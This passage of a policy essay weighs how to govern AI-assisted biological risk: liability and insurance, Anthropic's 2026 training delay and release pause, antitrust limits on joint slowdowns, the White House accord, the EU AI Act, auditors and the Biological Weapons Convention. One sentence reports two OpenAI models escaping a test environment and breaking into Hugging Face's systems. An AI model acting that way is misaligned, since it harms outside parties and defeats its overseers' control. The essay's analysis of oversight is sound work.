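Under ordinary American negligence law, a company can owe damages if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone. A victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to show what reasonable care required and that the model made a difference. The developer would argue that the attacker, a criminal acting independently, was to blame. These disputes make it hard to predict how much of the harm a company would pay for.

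The damages from a catastrophe would also exceed what any developer could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Bankruptcy limits how much a developer can be made to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does more to prevent moderate harms than to prevent the pandemics that biosecurity specialists worry about most.

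Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability, not replace it, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be open to lawsuits. Amodei also says that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Insurance can make liability work better because insurers have their own money at stake and can demand precautions before anything goes wrong. American boiler insurers sent inspectors into factories from the 1860s for this reason. Those insurers had many explosions to learn from, but no insurer has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a premium, and a single pandemic could produce more claims than an insurer could pay.

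Nuclear power had the same difficulty. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Operators now have to buy the available private cover and contribute to a shared pool if any one of them has a very costly accident. The Act also caps their total liability. The pool gives each operator a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety, but the industry needed a law to create the pool.

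### What happened with Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried to raise its standards voluntarily. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Members had to take part, but the association didn't punish those that did badly, and at first it didn't require outside audits.

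King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the emissions that factories report to the government to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they did so more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit penalties.

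Members may have differed from non-members in other ways that affect this comparison. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences and got a worse result for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

The same two researchers found a different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms people outside the company. The economic argument would predict this difference, although two studies of one industry can't prove that argument.

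An AI model that helps an attacker mainly harms outsiders, as pollution does, whereas an explosion in a chemical plant also harms the plant's owner. Responsible Care therefore suggests that AI companies may follow shared safety codes well where lapses hurt the companies themselves, for instance by letting a thief copy a valuable model, and less well where lapses hurt strangers. The Frontier Model Forum's list of biological safeguards is voluntary, much as Responsible Care's early codes were.

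Only a few companies develop the leading AI models, so each is easier to watch than one chemical maker among many. But researchers could test Responsible Care only because a 1986 law made factories report their toxic emissions. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish how often their models help with dangerous biology, so researchers might not be able to tell whether a code had worked.

### Anthropic's delay and pause in November 2026

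On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed two separate acts of restraint, which some news reports treated as one. First, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

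The second was a pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which weren't good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

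#### How much time the delay bought

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" for a company in this race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). His reason, in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), is that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set back a company's whole programme by six weeks, a three-month lead would shrink by half.

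Anthropic's postponement of one training run probably doesn't delay dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponement and estimated a median delay of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so staff could continue to improve the methods they would use in January.

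Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if repeated throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

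*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Gould and Bostock note that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Neither is specifically about biology.

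Two to three days measures only one kind of benefit. Anthropic can use all six weeks to secure its own model, which matters for biology because a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without any filter. A company can do this work well alone, although a thief who finds Anthropic too difficult to steal from may try a competitor.

#### What the pause and the share price suggest

The release pause is closer to the worked example, because Anthropic gives up sales to reduce misuse by outsiders. The pause keeps a more capable model away from the public while the filters are weak. It doesn't affect models already on sale, and it would lose much of its value if a rival released an equally capable model with worse filters. Anthropic alone also decides what standard the filters must meet and when they have met it.

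Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence against the claim that restraint is always expensive, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating at the time, and investors may have expected the delay to cost very little. The company is also diverting staff from other work. Nolan reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

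Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would be tempted to expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

It's too early to know whether any rival will copy Anthropic. If none does, the delay will have made one company's next model somewhat safer but hardly slowed the field. Under the example's invented numbers, though, going first would be the better choice if the chance of imitation is greater than one in 15.

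### When rivals agree

Each company in the example could act more easily if it could promise to restrict on condition that its rival did the same. American antitrust law makes that promise risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to sell less or a worse product can fall under the ban. This ban doesn't cover a company that decides by itself to hold back a model, because it has made no agreement.

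A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 is about this difference. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. The supposed agreement took place largely in public. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed its proposals the same day. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees.

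The plaintiffs object to the companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their complaint doesn't prove that an agreement existed, because rivals may hold the same opinion, and even say so on the same day, without promising one another anything.

An actual agreement between companies could violate antitrust law even if they made it with good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the association couldn't overrule it. A court might reject a safety defence of a private agreement to delay dangerous models for the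 same reason.

#### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work didn't need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to create an exemption by law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani.

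The Trump administration was also hostile. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

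The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. A joint slowdown would save them money and could protect whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was leading it. Companies that are allowed to discuss how long to delay a model could easily start discussing what to charge for it.

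However, much of the cooperation that would help with biology wouldn't slow anything down. After Anthropic banned the platform that was hiding its users, it warned the other AI companies affected. Developers could also share information about new attacks on their filters, or agree on a common way to test those filters, without limiting what anyone sells. A joint promise to withhold help with virology would be riskier, because it would make every company's product worse for some paying customers.

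Existing law may already allow much of this joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for it than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Regulators could also issue clearer guidance, an option that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered in November.

Guidance would make it safer to share warnings and tests, but it wouldn't make a reluctant rival restrict its model. A law requiring the same biology safeguards of every developer would force the rival to act, and companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit accept that AI companies may ask Congress for such a law.

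## National rules and outside audits

A voluntary agreement with the leading developers came before legislation. On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the four subscribers sued, executives of six American companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia.

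On paper, the accord closely resembles existing and proposed laws. Most include a safety plan, some testing and reports about problems. They differ much more in who checks the plan and what happens to a company that ignores it.

### The White House accord

The accord describes four layers of control. In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and risks during training and use, including biosecurity and chemical threats. In the second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems found. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes a separate assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three. Banks manage risk in a similar way, but they also have a government supervisor that can punish them.

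The accord creates no legal requirements and gives AI companies no such supervisor. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Supporters present the accord as the industry taking responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that his adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. There is also a practical case for the accord, since companies can start work on the four layers without waiting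 for Congress, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They also accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that companies preparing for record-breaking share sales would regulate themselves at the expense of profit. Raj Panjabi, the White House's top biosecurity official under President Biden, objected that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

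Panjabi's objection is especially serious for the outside audit, because an auditor can't tell whether a control works without knowing what it is supposed to achieve. Anthropic's narrow filter let through most or all of the work in three of the five cases the company disclosed in September. An honest auditor could still have approved the filter, because its purpose was only to keep novices away from known weapons.

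### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day of the accord, Democratic Senator Mark Warner sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, explains that a single objection defeats such a request. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so the result is poor evidence of how many senators oppose it.

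According to Roll Call, the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to prepare safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day.

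These provisions would fill several of the gaps that the Belfer Center identifies in federal law, which it says has no comprehensive system for requiring secure storage of model weights, review before release, outside audits or incident reports, or for stopping a release. However, a right to examine a model for 45 days does not necessarily include the power to stop its release. A different Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws.

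Cruz said that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, since the Commerce Department's June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, including people who used it for medicine. But Congress could let companies appeal quickly to a court and still require them to submit their models for testing.

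Cruz was working on his own bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said his committee could take up a bill only after the November election. Compulsory testing also has Republican support. In an article published on the day of the accord, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who rejected an antitrust exemption, called for mandatory testing before release. Republican Senator Thom Tillis suggested some form of certification, perhaps modelled on international standards for quality management.

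### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already puts extra, binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the main criterion as training that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

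The Act is written in general terms, so a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a company can comply. The Code's safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. Every signatory must assess the risk of chemical and biological weapons, among other risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show by other means that it does.

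The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem, impose a fine and have the model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

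The Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in Europe. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a lot for biology because few outsiders would notice if a company ignored a bad test result.

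Incident reporting is useful only if companies report promptly. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The incident happened shortly before the Act's enforcement powers took effect, so a similar one now would be a fairer test of the law.

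#### The gap for biological design tools

The Act covers chatbots better than it covers specialised biology tools. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points out that the Act's criteria for identifying systemic risk include the handling of biological sequences. But the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. So a tool that generates proteins could fall outside these rules no matter how dangerous it is.

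*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such tool, a large protein model. It finds the Act's wording ambiguous and concludes that requiring developers of models like ESM3 to assess and reduce dual-use risks would be desirable. Training ESM3 took roughly 10²⁴ calculations, more than the first threshold but only a tenth of the main one for systemic risk. The Commission could clarify its guidelines without a new law, but many design tools are much smaller and would remain outside even the revised guidelines.

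### GovAI's three criticisms

The Act gives developers a lot of freedom in how they assess biological risk, even for the models it clearly covers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes three criticisms and nine recommendations, prioritizing five of them.

GovAI first objects that officials can't easily compare different companies' results, because test methods, baselines and reporting formats vary. For Fable 5, Anthropic relied partly on exercises with scientists with doctorates, while OpenAI listed six automated tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. An official with both reports would struggle to say which model was more dangerous. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June, notes that there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards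 work.

GovAI wants developers to report biological uplift in a standard format, together with results showing how well their safeguards resist misuse. Companies could give these results to the AI Office in confidence, which would keep details such as a filter's miss rate away from attackers. But a standard format may lead companies to concentrate on the tests it contains and neglect others.

The second criticism is that evaluations mostly cover the public version of a model. Trusted-access versions can have quite different safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, has no real-time blocking. GovAI recommends evaluating these restricted versions too, which seems right because they have the most biological ability. The evaluation should cover the vetting as well as the model, because the safety of these versions depends heavily on it.

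GovAI also complains that the AI Office can see little of what a company does after finding a biological risk. It recommends procedures for monitoring models after release, passing concerns to senior staff and reporting incidents. It also recommends that companies link each threshold of dangerous ability to a named response, so that an official can check whether the company carried it out.

GovAI might benefit professionally from more testing, since it belongs to the group of organisations that the AI Office has hired to help assess chemical and biological risks. But anyone can check its main complaints by comparing the companies' published reports. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code, while companies could adopt others immediately.

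### State laws and the threat of a federal override

In the United States, the broadest binding rules on frontier models have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

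A company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

Neither state sets a standard for how safe a model must be or requires an outside audit. A company could publish a weak plan, follow it and stay within the law. But California's attorney general can at least seek a penalty when a company breaks its published plan.

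| Arrangement | Main requirement | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | The company, its board and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Warner's bill (not enacted) | Safety plans; access for a federal board 45 days before release | The AI Safety Board | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | Testing and reduction of systemic risks; incident reports | The AI Office | Orders, withdrawal from the market, or fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
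| California's law | A published risk plan; incident reports | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's law (from January 2027) | A published risk plan; incident reports | A state office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The maximum penalties differ greatly for a developer with worldwide turnover of $10 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, while one violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million under Warner's bill. California's $1 million would hardly be noticeable, so bad publicity from a prosecution would probably deter the company more than the fine.

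Some politicians want Congress to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI regulation from a tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The idea of a congressional override returned in the Senate draft of September 2026, and Cruz said on the day of the accord that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules. Congress had not passed an override by then.

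A single federal rule makes sense for biology because pathogens cross state borders and the same model is sold everywhere. Whether overriding state laws would improve safety depends on what replaces them. If Congress replaced them with only the accord, American developers would lose the few enforceable duties they have.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

To check a company's claims properly, outsiders need to see what its staff see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

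OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedding evaluators is an improvement on testing a finished model for a few days before release. An embedded evaluator might find out that a filter had been off for months, as Anthropic's was for contractors, without waiting for the company to disclose it. Being at both companies could also help METR recognise when one is doing unusually badly.

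The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, however. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't send them away, whereas evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for it.

A field experiment on pollution shows how much it can matter when auditors depend on the companies they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.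 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators are much more visible than factory auditors and have reputations to protect, but the same remedies could work for them. A government could choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the company.

The Belfer Center proposes licensing private auditors, with government setting the outcomes and technical standards. This would partly address auditors' conflict of interest, because careless auditors could lose their licences. It wouldn't remove the conflict if companies could still choose the most lenient licensed firm.

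#### Redaction and biology

Companies have a stronger case for redaction in biology than in most fields, because a report explaining exactly how someone got past a filter could help the next person do it. But a company may also be tempted to redact a passage because it is embarrassing, and readers who see only the redacted report can't tell which reason applied. One solution would be to send the full report to a government body with secure premises, which could check whether each redaction was justified.

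None of the embedded groups specialises in biosecurity. METR is best known for measuring how much work a model can do by itself, and Goodfire for studying how models work internally. They may be well placed to judge whether a company follows its procedures, but less able to judge whether a model should answer a question about vaccines. SecureBio has the biological expertise, but its published work for OpenAI was a pre-release model test. An embedded biologist who could examine the filter's mistakes and the decisions on trusted access would fill this gap.

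#### Government testers

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute already test models in cooperation with developers. Such institutes don't depend on AI companies for their income and can use classified information about weapons programmes, which a private evaluator may never see. They can also compare models from several companies under the same conditions.

The two institutes' main weakness is that they have worked largely by agreement with companies. Neither has a general power to stop a release, so a company could go ahead whatever the testers found. Warner's proposed board would at least have a right of access. The EU's AI Office has that right and the power to act on what it finds, but its staff are new to the job.

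### Who oversees Anthropic's laboratory

AI companies now also do biology themselves, which rules about selling models don't fully cover. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Anthropic will use robots run by Claude at its new laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company hasn't made clear what it will study there and says only that the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically". Anthropic has also developed software that lets Claude control laboratory equipment, spot errors in an experiment and fix them.

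There is no public evidence of dangerous work at the laboratory. But it combines steps that are usually separate, and outsiders have fewer chances to object when one company's model proposes an experiment, its robots carry it out and its staff review it.

American biosafety rules cover only part of the dual-use risk. Anyone who holds pathogens on the federal list of dangerous agents, including private companies, must register with the government. California's workplace rules require a biosafety plan where laboratory staff work with certain germs that spread through the air. The National Institutes of Health requires a committee with at least two outside members to review work with recombinant DNA, but only at institutions it funds. A privately funded laboratory that avoids listed pathogens may therefore face little outside review of its choice of research.

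California requires large AI developers that assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency-management office. In principle, these could cover Claude's work in the laboratory. But the office is unlikely to have anyone who can judge an experimental plan, and the company decides how to assess the risk.

Anthropic could reasonably set up a biosafety committee with outside members, whether or not the law requires one, and let it see what the model proposed as well as what the staff approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required local approval for recombinant DNA work since 1977, regardless of who funds it, and has become one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. This example makes it hard to argue that outside review drives the industry away, though it can't prove that every such rule is harmless.

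### Agreeing on warning signs and actions in advance

Audits and incident reports produce information, but someone still has to decide when to act on it. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues for making that decision beforehand. His example is from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to watch for sustained spread between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and held off.

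Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three warning signs:

- Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. He would have independent evaluators test models before release to look for this.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. Detecting this would require watermarks and tracing for biological design tools.
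- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Here he would expand screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

All of these concern what people can do in the physical world, so a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question wouldn't be enough. This fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which better advice didn't clearly lead to more finished experiments.

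*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's current policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold. It quotes Anthropic as saying that "many models already" give significant help with new weapons if the wording of its upper threshold is taken "at face value". Anthropic treats the wording as a poor guide to the risk and uses its judgement instead.

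Judgement has some advantages over a fixed number, which can turn out to measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's 50% threshold on its protein-picking test did. But when the company writes the threshold, interprets it and loses money if the model crosses it, outsiders have no way to hold the company to the original meaning. If the company agreed the threshold with a government or an independent panel, it could still be revised, but not by the company alone just after the result arrived.

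Panjabi's proposal needs more work before anyone could use it. Most of the measures he attaches to the warning signs either detect a problem or are defences that would be useful already. The bird flu plan was more specific, because everyone knew that spread between people would mean briefing the president and perhaps spending billions on vaccines. An equivalent for AI might require a company to suspend general access to a model's advanced biology capabilities within 48 hours of a confirmed result, while officials warned DNA suppliers.

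The signs also need numerical thresholds. Without them, it is unclear whether the small and uncertain advantage that Hong and colleagues found would count as a "substantial" reduction in the experience required. If the agreed trigger were a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, their trial would probably not have detected it. A trigger like this would need larger and more frequent trials, which somebody would have to fund. Otherwise, a failure to detect the effect could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

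### Expertise, speed and the cost to small developers

Governments can hire the expertise they need to regulate AI, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Opponents of binding rules often argue that governments don't understand the technology well enough, and there is some support for this view. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes an evaluation unit of 36 people responsible for judging models from companies that employ thousands. But outside specialists can add to that expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological tests for the AI Office, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, and had already won a similar contract from CAISI.

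That reply has its limits, because very few organisations can do this work. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI, and European and American officials have also hired it. If its methods failed to detect a danger, both OpenAI and its regulators might miss it. Governments will need some biologists of their own who can at least question what their contractors tell them.

A more difficult objection is that rules age quickly. The EU identifies systemic risk mainly by how much computing power was used in training, yet a small protein model can matter more for biology than a large chatbot. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting lasting duties in the law and technical details in a document that experts can update. The EU did this with its Code of Practice, and the Commission can also change the computing threshold without a new Act. But flexibility has a drawback, since much of what GovAI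 criticises comes from leaving the details to developers. Fixed reporting duties, combined with test methods that officials review every six months or so, would probably work better than entirely fixed or entirely flexible rules.

Strict rules could protect the leading companies from competition, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for auditors and lawyers while a start-up may not be able to. California addresses this by placing its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold likewise exempts developers that train only modest models.

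These exemptions suit general-purpose models, which have needed a lot of money to reach the frontier, but they work badly for design tools, because a university group with a small budget can build one that deserves scrutiny. Exempting such a group leaves its tool unchecked, while giving it the same paperwork as Google might end the project. A government could instead test the few most worrying tools at public expense and leave the rest alone, which would cost far less than asking every laboratory to hire an auditor.

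## International agreements and bodies

A national law reaches only the companies, laboratories and suppliers that one government can inspect or punish. Someone living under strict rules can still download an open-weight model from abroad, train it on foreign data and order DNA from a third country. Laboratory work can now cross borders too. Asia Times reports that in February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory. Such a laboratory could serve a customer on another continent. A resulting outbreak could spread to countries with strict rules as easily as to those with none.

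Some measures can work without every country taking part. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of them. DNA suppliers and developers of design tools work in dozens of countries, so controls on them need much wider membership. Both kinds of agreement are hard to reach, because the United States and China distrust each other and the forums that include nearly every country usually require unanimous consent.

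### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under it, more than 185 states have promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to make a vaccine, but a state may not hold biological agents of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification.

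The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons made with AI. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus that a state designed with AI for use as a weapon would be as illegal as a natural virus kept for the same purpose. Asia Times points out that the Convention contains no provisions for AI, but this affects prevention more than the ban. The treaty doesn't require developers to test their models or suppliers to screen their orders. It leaves each state to pass laws that stop people on its territory from making biological weapons, and states have done this very unevenly.

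The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in December 2026 that it lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify that states comply, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. When Russia brought accusations about laboratories in Ukraine to the Council in 2022, only China voted with it.

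The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union exploited the lack of inspection more than any other country. It helped to launch the treaty and then built Biopreparat, which was part of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

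Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings for two decades, views it more favorably. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as people had feared. That is plausible but hard to prove, since many states also found such weapons too unpredictable to use. The treaty would matter more if AI made them predictable.

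### The talks in December 2026

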